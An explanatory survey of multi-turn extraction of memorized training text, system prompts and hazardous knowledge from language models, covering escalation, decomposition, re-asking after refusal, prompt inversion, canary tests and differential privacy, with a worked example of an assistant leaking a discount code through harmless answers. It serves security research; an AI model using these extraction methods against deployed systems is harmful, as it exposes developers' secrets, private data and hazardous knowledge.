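# Why language models protect some kinds of information better than others against multi-turn extraction

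## Three kinds of protected information and how extraction works

Companies that deploy language models expect them to withhold three main kinds of information, even from a user who keeps asking. The first is passages that the model memorized from its training data. The second is the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role, rules and tools. The third is hazardous knowledge, general knowledge that could give someone real help with, for example, a biological or chemical weapon. Extraction means getting the model to output this information or reveal it through its answers. In multi-turn extraction, the attacker spreads the effort over several messages, each of which may depend on the model's earlier replies.

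Attackers recover the three kinds of information at very different rates, sometimes from the same model. A system prompt of about 120,000 characters leaked when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). But when the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 that July, it found no dependable way to make the model assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Broader tests show a similar gap. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker on 41 commercial models. It needed 2.8 conversational turns on average to get an account of the system prompt, and only a single request for 33 of the models. By contrast, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute spent over seven hours getting past one system's safeguards on biological misuse,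 according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Some of this gap exists because some system prompts are barely guarded. Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompt itself, and when the programmer and blogger Willison asked Claude about a passage missing from the published version, the model listed the unpublished blocks. Extracting such a prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can keep a secret. The strong protection is also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies credits dedicated investment by developers for the fact that biological misuse requests took hours to jailbreak. Other harmful requests took about ten minutes on the same model. FAR.AI broke two other leading models in its tests for under $300 each.

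### Where a model keeps what it knows

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete. Because of that randomness, the model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

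The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Developers first set them by training the model to predict an enormous body of text, and they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The context window is the text that the model can take into account while it replies: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any documents that the software has fetched. A new conversation normally starts with only the system prompt. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and scores for good and bad replies to teach the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. This makes certain replies unlikely but mostly doesn't erase what the model learned earlier, which is why a model that first refuses a request can later answer it.

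The three kinds of protected information differ in where they sit, and in three further respects.

| | Memorized text | System prompt | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Exact strings that the weights can reproduce | Text in the context window | General knowledge in the weights |
| What marks it as protected | Nothing | An instruction | Its meaning |
| What guards it | Deduplication of training data, output filters | The same instruction, and training to obey it | Refusals and classifiers |
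| What counts as a leak | Exact or nearly exact text | Exact text, a paraphrase, or answers that give the content away | Help that someone could use |

A memorized passage comes with no instruction to withhold it, so a model that can reproduce both a private email and a nursery rhyme may have no cue that the email is sensitive. Protections therefore mostly work outside the conversation. Deduplication removes repeated copies from the training data, because models memorize repeated text more readily, and an output filter checks each finished reply for text that must not appear.

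Information in a system prompt is marked as secret only if the developer adds a confidentiality instruction, a line telling the model not to reveal it. That instruction applies to one deployment, and the same string may be public in another. Developers also train models to rank developers' instructions above users', an ordering they call the instruction hierarchy. But the model has to read the secret to do its work, so the secret can influence any reply. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) instructed eight commercial models to protect a number, asked them harmless, unrelated questions, and recovered the number from their replies. The training company SecureFlag, explaining a 2026 risk category from the software-security group OWASP, advises developers to assume that users can discover hidden context and to keep passwords out of it.

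Hazardous knowledge can be identified by its meaning. A harm refusal, the trained habit of declining requests whose answer could help someone cause harm, has to work for any phrasing, in any deployment, with no instruction in the context. Many developers also add safeguard classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and block a defined class of content. For instance, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* describes how prompts to Claude Fable 5 pass through classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other subjects. A confidentiality instruction usually has no second model enforcing it, so any comparison between the two kinds of protection has to separate the model's effect from the classifier's.

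The amount of information an attacker needs also differs. A PIN takes only four digits, while usable help with a weapon takes many correct steps, and a model that has stopped refusing may still get them wrong. AISI notes about its own results that compliance with a harmful request does not establish that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it. Harm refusals may therefore appear strong partly because the attacker needs a longer answer.

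### How a conversation becomes an attack

With a single question, the attacker gets one reply and has to put the whole aim into one message. A conversation removes both limits. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, write the reply at turn *t* as a random draw

*r*ₜ ~ V( · | *q*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁ ),

where V is the model under attack, *q*ₜ is the newest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is everything that came before it, beginning with the system prompt. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.) The attacker writes *q*ₜ directly. Over several turns the attacker also shapes *H*, since each message and each reply becomes part of the history on which the next reply depends.

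In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with an innocent request and moves toward the target in small steps, so that each request looks like a modest extension of what the model has already answered. An attacker can also split the request into parts, none of which looks alarming alone, and combine the answers afterwards. If the parts go into separate conversations, no single transcript contains the aim. Li and colleagues conclude that checking individual messages can miss gradual escalation, and that even checking whole conversations can miss a request divided among several of them.

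A cruder method is to press the model after it refuses. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten models in a question-answering application whose prompt contained instructions and short reference documents. An attack in the first message succeeded in 17.7% of runs. A second message, which reproached the model for leaving something out and repeated the demand, raised the figure to 86.2%. In a smaller comparison of 400 runs per model, repeating the demand without the reproach succeeded about 47% of the time, compared with about 87% when the reproach was included. The models dated from 2023 and early 2024 and had no defenses switched on, so the experiment is better evidence that a second message matters than of how much a current product would leak.

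Asking for a continuation is particularly suited to extracting memorized text. Models generate text by continuing what they are given, so an attacker who supplies the beginning of a memorized passage may get the rest. If the model refuses, the attacker can repeat the request in a new conversation, where the refusal is no longer in the context window. Because the model's replies also vary randomly, the same request may succeed on another try.

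Li and colleagues studied attacks that stay within one conversation, comparing deliberate attacks with controls that matched them in context length or number of queries. Success depended more on how deliberately the attacker had organized the turns around a goal than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries.

An attacker may need only a few hints to work out a secret. Suppose a garden shop runs an assistant whose system prompt contains a staff discount code, FERN20, and an instruction not to reveal it. A customer asks for the code, and the assistant politely declines. The customer then asks what discounts the shop has and learns that staff get 20% off. When the customer asks whether the codes follow a pattern, the assistant explains that each one is a plant followed by the size of the discount. The customer next gets some advice about a dark corner of the garden and asks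 whether the plant in the staff code would do well there. The assistant says it would, as long as the customer doesn't mind a plant that never flowers. The customer guesses that the plant is a fern and enters FERN20 at the checkout.

The assistant never printed the code, so a filter searching its replies for that string would have found nothing. Each answer was also reasonable for a shop assistant to give. The answers were a leak only because of the instruction, and to recognize the leak the model would have had to infer what they revealed together. If the same customer had asked how to turn garden chemicals into a weapon, a refusal would have come from post-training, because the shop's prompt doesn't cover that request. The model should refuse it in any other shop too.

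### Why published success rates do not line up

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, sessions or targets in which extraction succeeded, depending on the study. An attempt is one complete try, whether it takes one message or many. The figure in the title of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) is a share of models. The same paper cites a survey that counted applications and found 92.2% of 14,904 customized versions of ChatGPT vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Agarwal and colleagues counted runs. A model that leaks once in fifty runs could be recorded as a failure in a count of models but have a 2% success rate in a count of runs.

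The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter even more. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reexamined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgment. The other had only one response to submit. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison was weak evidence of which method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to an older open model, Llama 2 7B, with no jailbreak at all. Keeping the best of 50 replies at a high randomness setting gave a success rate of 83%. The best specialized attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different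 judge.

The two studies also define success differently. Agarwal and colleagues counted a leak when a reply reproduced the instructions or the documents with a text overlap of at least 0.90. On a small hand-labeled sample, this rule identified every real leak, but only 64% of the first-turn replies it flagged were real. If that sample is typical, the 17.7% first-turn rate is too high and the jump after the second message was larger than reported. Zheng and colleagues used a far looser test, counting success when repeated attempts on a model produced accounts of the system prompt that agreed with one another. They report success on all 41 models, but only 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim, and 68% amounted to a basic identity and generic guidelines. Agreement closely tracked accuracy in trials where the researchers knew the true prompt. For a model whose prompt nobody outside the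 company has seen, though, a stock self-description repeated each time would also score well.

The judges that score attacks are often automated, and they also make errors. Suppose attacks on two models truly succeed half the time. If the judge recognizes 90% of successes on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. If it recognizes 76% of successes on the second model and miscounts 16% of failures, it will report 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to show that equally safe systems can look different even when the judge is equally accurate on both. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) stresses that small samples add further noise.

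Two results from the last week of July 2026 measured resistance to extraction in different ways. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had drawn biological-weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Two days later, FAR.AI announced that two leading models had withstood every attack it ran. FAR.AI was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same system. To count, a method had to work on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost an attacker more than $14,000 for each of those two models. Both findings can be true because Cisco measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded, while FAR.AI measured the cost of a reusable method.

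The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not rank published multi-turn rates, because the studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. That is probably right for small differences. A gap between a few messages and several hours of expert work is harder to explain by differences in method, though a loose definition of a leaked prompt explains part of it. The most useful evidence comes from studies that hold the attacker, the budget and the judge constant and change only the kind of information.

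Even a fair comparison of rates would not explain why they differ. A model may learn to keep secrets on instruction and refuse harmful requests through two separate mechanisms, or through one mechanism with two triggers. It is also unclear which behavior holds up better in situations that training did not cover. If the mechanism is shared, work on harm refusals should also make system prompts safer, and an attack that disables one behavior should weaken the other. If the mechanisms are separate, years of work on biological safeguards may have done almost nothing to protect secrets such as the discount code.

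## What mathematics says about repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Take two invented kinds of secret, one that leaks on 8% of attempts and one that leaks on 5%.

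| Attempts | *p* = 8% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 57% | 40% |
| 50 | 98% | 92% |

The gap between the two secrets' chances of leaking widens at first, but after 50 attempts both have very probably leaked. A study that allows many attempts and reports only the final success rate can therefore make two kinds of information look equally exposed. However, a 95% chance of success takes 36 attempts on the less protected secret and 59 on the better protected one, and the ratio is about the same for any other chance of success.

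### Where the simple formula fails

In real targets, *p* varies. Suppose half the targets in a category leak on 10% of attempts and the other half never leak. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, as in the table's last column. But after 50 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about half the targets, and further attempts barely help.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all *n* attempts had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *n*⁻ᵇ for some constant *b*. This happens because a few requests have success rates close to zero, and after many attempts these account for nearly all the remaining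 failures. Llama 3 8B, an older model, had no requests this hard. Every request succeeded within the sampling budget, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

A short test can't easily distinguish a very hard target from an impossible one. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, since at that rate 100 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating how success rates vary across targets and forecasting from that estimate. On synthetic data, this method predicted the exponent *b* with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fitting.

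Independence also fails when the attacker learns from each reply. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) compared attackers who paraphrased a fixed request with attackers who revised each query based on earlier replies. They tested seven models on three tasks: extracting system prompts, getting answers to harmful requests, and recovering text that the researchers had made a model unlearn. They estimated the mutual information between each reply and the target, which is the average amount by which a reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the target. For the attackers who adapted, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. The paraphrasing attackers needed far more queries and did not show this relationship.

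The number of queries attackers needed also depended heavily on what the product displayed. Attackers who saw only the reply needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen.

### Leaking a secret without printing it

One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is correct. A random string of 16 case-sensitive letters and digits has 62¹⁶ possible values, so it holds 16 × log₂ 62, or about 95 bits. A truthful yes or no gives at most one bit. An attacker who could halve the remaining possibilities with every question would need 96 answers for this string and 14 for a four-digit PIN.

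An exact-string filter, like the one that would have missed the garden shop's discount code, therefore puts no limit on how much information gets out.

Kaneko and Baldwin give a lower limit on the number of queries. If a secret has *K* equally likely values, each reply gives at most *I* bits, and the attacker accepts a probability *α* of getting the secret wrong, then the attacker needs

*N* ≥ ((1 − *α*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

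With one bit per reply and a 1% error rate, the 16-character string takes at least 94 queries. If the model gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, each reply carries only 0.53 bits and the minimum rises to 176. Occasional lies therefore slow the attacker down without stopping the leak. (Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler bound, log₂(1/*α*)/*I*, for targets with only two values. It can't hold there in general, because one fully informative reply would settle a yes-or-no question with no error.)

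### Harmless answers that add up

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures leaks of hazardous knowledge by what the attacker learns, because the same facts can appear in many different answers and there is no single secret string whose leaked bits could be counted. The paper distinguishes security adversaries, who try to force a forbidden reply, from inferential adversaries, who work out forbidden knowledge from individually acceptable replies. An inferential adversary can make partial progress with every answer, whereas a jailbreak either succeeds or fails.

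If *p*₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a harmful question before the conversation, and *p*₁ is the confidence afterwards, the leakage is

*p*₁ log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

The logarithm measures the proportional growth in the attacker's confidence. The factor *p*₁ gives little weight to growth that leaves the attacker almost as ignorant as before. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as a hundred times more leakage. By this definition, the same reply can leak a dangerous amount to a novice and almost nothing to an expert who already knew it.

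Glukhov and colleagues tested this idea by having a small model attack a larger one by splitting up harmful questions, while a safety filter checked the larger model's inputs and outputs. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so the leakage score measures only growing confidence in the right option on a test. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition scored 0.95 on the biology questions, against 0.43 for PAIR, a method that keeps rewriting a jailbreak until it works. Decomposition also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. On the chemistry questions, the same attacker's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

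One defense is to limit the expected leakage of each reply. But *k* replies may leak *k* times as much as one, plus an additional amount if the replies depend on one another. To keep the total leakage from 100 questions below a given limit, the developer has to hold each reply to about a hundredth of that total. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that enforces the per-reply limit by returning the model's real answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. If the worst question would leak ten times the per-reply limit, the mechanism answers only one time in ten, and an honest user with a question it covers gets a tenth of the value.

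A more general proof shows that any defense of this type restricts what honest users can learn, especially when their questions resemble the harmful one. This would affect a biology student far more than someone asking for a recipe. The mechanism also requires knowing the most that any attacker could learn from any reply, which nobody knows how to calculate for a real model.

### A guarantee for training records

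For memorized text, there is a way to limit what any number of questions can reveal. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, define it as follows. A randomized procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one individual's data, and any set *O* of possible results,

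Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

The result here is the whole trained model. A smaller ε means the two datasets lead to more similar models, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 2, so that e^ε is about 7.4, and δ is negligible. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of reproducing a record from a model trained without it, training on the record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million.

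Repeated questions don't weaken this limit, because the replies depend on the training data only through the weights. It would still apply if an attacker asked a billion questions or downloaded the weights and studied them directly. By contrast, if a limit applies to each reply's leakage, the bound on total leakage grows with the number of questions.

Developers usually get this guarantee with a training method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training uses each batch of examples to calculate how to adjust the model's weights. DP-SGD limits how much each example can influence the adjustment, then adds random noise to mask any one example's contribution. The noise makes training less efficient. McKenna and colleagues found that the best model for a given amount of computing is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. They also found that extra computing sometimes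 brings little improvement unless the developer also adds data or accepts a larger ε.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They also tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected none, even counting near matches, while all the ordinary Gemma models showed some. A test like this, or one that measures exposure with planted strings, can miss memorization, whereas the privacy guarantee limits it in advance.

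However, the guarantee covers only one sequence. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. With seven copies, the exponent grows from 2 to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, which is hardly a limit. The formal protection is therefore weakest for repeated text, which models memorize most readily. In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model's answers essentially do not reflect a fact found in only one sequence, but that it can generally supply a fact found in many. Differential privacy therefore does little to stop a model from revealing hazardous knowledge that is spread over many textbooks and papers.

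Training VaultGemma for privacy also lowered its quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completions, it scored below GPT-2. Sinha and McKenna put the overall gap at roughly five years of progress.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim for accuracy. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before the source articles existed, scored 39.1%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small model on invented facts. When ε was 13 or lower, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times during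 training. The private models often filled such gaps with false statements, so a user may not notice that anything is missing.

### Why a system prompt has no such guarantee

To give a system prompt the same protection, a developer would have to ensure that the model's replies were nearly the same whatever the prompt contained. But developers write system prompts to change the replies. *PromptKeeper* (2024), a paper on defending system prompts, notes that only withholding the prompt from the model makes it perfectly private, and then the model can't follow it.

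Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) prove in *TRAP* that when a model must use private data, such as a passport number to book a flight, no instruction can guarantee both that it completes the task and that the chance of a leak is zero, if the attacker can keep trying for long enough. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so *p* is never zero, and the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once approaches certainty as attempts accumulate.

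The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it is a poor guide to practical safety. Even a model that has never seen the passport number has a tiny chance of producing it. If that chance, *p*, were one in a trillion per attempt, an attacker would need about 700 billion tries for a 50% chance of getting the number.

Moon and colleagues propose keeping the data from the model. Their software replaces each private value with a placeholder, and the booking tool fills in the real value when it runs. This prevented most leaks and kept task accuracy close to its original level. A shop could protect a discount code the same way, by keeping it in the checkout software. The method suits values the model only has to pass along, but it can't hide instructions the model has to read and follow.

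System prompts can often be reconstructed from ordinary replies. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a small model to infer a system prompt from 64 short outputs, obtained with four innocent requests, such as asking the assistant to describe itself. They tested it on 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store of customized chatbots. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 65.5% of the reconstructions as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the originals, although little of the wording matched. Such a reconstruction is enough to copy a product, but the method can miss an instruction that takes effect only when the user types a certain keyword. *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (2026) extends the approach to the hidden instruction files that AI agents load for particular tasks.

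Exact wording is easier to recover when the prompt is short. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. From a single reply by a very small Qwen model, it recovered about 65% of user prompts exactly. The rate fell to 17% for replies from a Llama model with a different vocabulary. These prompts were only 25 to 30 tokens long, and a reply often repeats much of the question, so a system prompt of several pages would probably be much harder to recover. Uninformative replies also hinder reconstruction. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs only five outputs but struggles when the prompt restricts the model to replies such as strings of symbols.

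Open-ended writing can reveal a secret even when the task doesn't involve it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. The researchers then showed a second model two stories and asked which was written with a given word in mind. It was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which amounts to about a quarter of a bit per story. Evidence this weak can accumulate across many replies. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a way to choose between two possible hidden prompts by adding it up, after removing any replies that openly reveal the prompt.

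Stronger instructions could backfire. When Holtzman and West told GPT-5.4 only to keep the word secret, the guesser picked the right story 42% of the time. When they told it to avoid everything associated with the word, the figure fell to 9%, so an attacker who knew about the instruction could choose the other story and be right 91% of the time. But the stronger instruction did make the word harder to name outright. Across the models tested, guessers named it in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45.

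Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret words. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and a reply that stays the same whatever the secret is can't reveal it. A random password that doesn't affect ordinary replies is also safe from this kind of reconstruction, at least as long as no one asks about it.

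## Canaries planted in training data

A developer who wants to know whether a model leaks private training text usually has no list of the secrets in that text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, therefore planted their own secrets, which they called canaries, in the training data. Because they chose each canary and how often it appeared, they could measure how well the model memorized it.

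### How a canary test works

The tester writes a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blanks, and fills the blanks with random digits. The tester then inserts the sentence into the training data a chosen number of times and trains the model as usual. Skill with language doesn't help a model predict random digits, so if the trained model assigns these digits a much higher probability than other sequences, it has almost certainly memorized them.

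To find out, the tester computes the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each possible number in the gap, and sorts the numbers from most to least likely. The canary's position in this list is its rank. If there are |*R*| possible strings, then

exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ (rank).

Nine digits allow a billion numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure |
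|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit |

Guessing the number without the model takes about 500 million tries on average. An attacker who works down the model's list needs as many tries as the canary's rank, so each extra bit of exposure halves the number of tries. A canary that was not in the training data could have any rank, and its typical exposure is about 1.

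In one test, Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on five megabytes of financial news with the canary 281265017 added. The canary was the most likely of the billion possibilities under the model, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

A top rank doesn't mean that the model will readily print the number. The likeliest digit after "The random number is" was 0, while the canary began with 2, so anyone who always took the likeliest next digit would have missed it. The researchers therefore wrote a search that explores the most promising partial numbers first. It found a fully memorized canary after about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion needed to check every number. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed 29.9 because they come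 from a curve fitted to a sample of the probabilities.)

The search also worked on real secrets. Some employees of the energy company Enron had put credit card or social security numbers in emails that a regulator later published. The researchers trained a separate model on each of these employees' emails and recovered three of the ten numbers they looked for. Exposure scores are comparable only between secrets of the same form. An exposure of 32 was enough to extract a nine-digit social security number, but 36 was not enough for a 16-digit credit card number, which has ten million times as many possible values.

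These models were tiny and were trained on the same small dataset many times. Memorization was much weaker in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for the search to find it.

### Why models memorize some passages and not others

Canaries are artificial, so later researchers also tested ordinary training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave models the tokens preceding a passage in the training data. They counted the passage as extractable if the model, choosing the most likely token at each step, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Their main models had between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about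 800 gigabytes of text.

The share of passages that could be extracted rose with model size, repetition in the training data and prompt length. In a sample that deliberately overrepresented repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to that share. With the largest model, 33% of passages were extractable from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. Good guessing explains little of this, since GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed only about 6% of the passages, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%. In a random sample of the Pile, where most text isn't heavily repeated, the estimated share for the largest model was far lower, with a lower bound of 1%.

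That study could only observe repetition already in the data. Heavily repeated passages, such as software licenses, may also be easier to predict, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Hubble* by assigning the repetition at random. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions up to 256 times each. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the training text.

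The larger model memorized text after fewer copies, as the earlier work had suggested. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less of almost every kind of text when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows the size of the training corpus.

The prompt again affected how much an attacker could extract. With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, after 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of it could get the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the person's name did significantly worse. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that models recall repeated book excerpts much better when prompted with the opening than with text from a random point inside.

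The timing results are harder to turn into advice because they conflict. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had not retained text inserted only during the first quarter of training, and that it memorized more when text was inserted only during the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout. They recommend placing sensitive text early. But in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect of timing can reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to sort banking queries, and planted four-digit codes that each appeared eight times. The maximum exposure for such a code is 13.3 bits.

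| When the code appeared | Median exposure, constant learning rate | Median exposure, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. When it stayed constant, the most recent codes left the strongest trace, but when it fell toward the end, as it does in many training runs, the late codes left almost none. Putting sensitive text early in training is therefore safe advice only for schedules where someone has tested it.

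Most of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and size can greatly affect how much a model memorizes. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that memorized entire documents after seeing them once, while small models in the same experiments memorized hardly anything. Appearing only once in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that text is safe in a large model, particularly if it appears late in training or in a small dataset.

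Even heavy repetition need not lead to memorization if the developer changes the training method. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most planted book passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, scoring above 0.95 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. This method leaves out a few tokens, here 2%, when calculating how to adjust the weights. The model is never trained to predict those tokens, so when it tries to recite a passage, its output soon departs from the text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on two open models that used the method, gives a score of about 0.18 on planted passages for both the 8- and the 70-billion-parameter version, which is about the same as the score for unrelated books.

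### One attempt or many

The 2022 study tested each passage once using greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. But a chat user can ask again and may get a different reply. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact passage in one random attempt. They did this without repeated sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. The formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance of at least one success.

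Greedy decoding can miss a memorized passage. In one example, a model with 12 billion parameters ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked the next one second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the passage. With random sampling, the model would produce all 50 tokens correctly in 16.2% of attempts.

Hayes and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, using Pythia, a family of open models trained on that collection. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails, while repeated attempts extracted up to 9.04%. With the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models in the wrong order. Under that test, Pythia 1B appeared to leak more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of random attempts.

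Testing with greedy decoding can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. A user sampling at random would need more than 17 attempts per email to have an even chance of extracting as many emails from Pythia 2.8B as greedy decoding did.

Tests that require an exact match miss some leaks, since a passage with one changed comma can be just as damaging. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities that a model will produce many close variants of a passage. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 36% chance of producing it nearly word for word. The paper counts a passage as extractable if a single attempt has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it. Including close variants raised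 the extractable share of Wikipedia passages tested on OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

An attacker can also vary the prompt and the model. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (December 2025), More, Ganesh and Farnadi sampled 100,000 sequences from Pythia's training data. They tried prompts of different lengths, five model sizes and several checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). They counted a passage as extracted if any combination produced it.

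Using several checkpoints instead of one raised the extraction rate about 1.5 times, and combining the different kinds of variation at least doubled it. The gain came from passages that only some setups could extract. A short prompt sometimes worked where a long one failed, and smaller models reproduced some passages that the largest did not. In a separate test on 2,000 pieces of personal information, the best single setup extracted 22% and the combination of checkpoints extracted 33%.

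Estimates from a single try can therefore be too low by a factor of two or more, and a company that releases many versions of a model gives attackers additional chances. However, the experiment made extraction easier, because More and colleagues already had the text that preceded each passage and could check every answer against the original. An attacker without the original would also have to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, which is feasible for a credit card number but much harder for a private remark.

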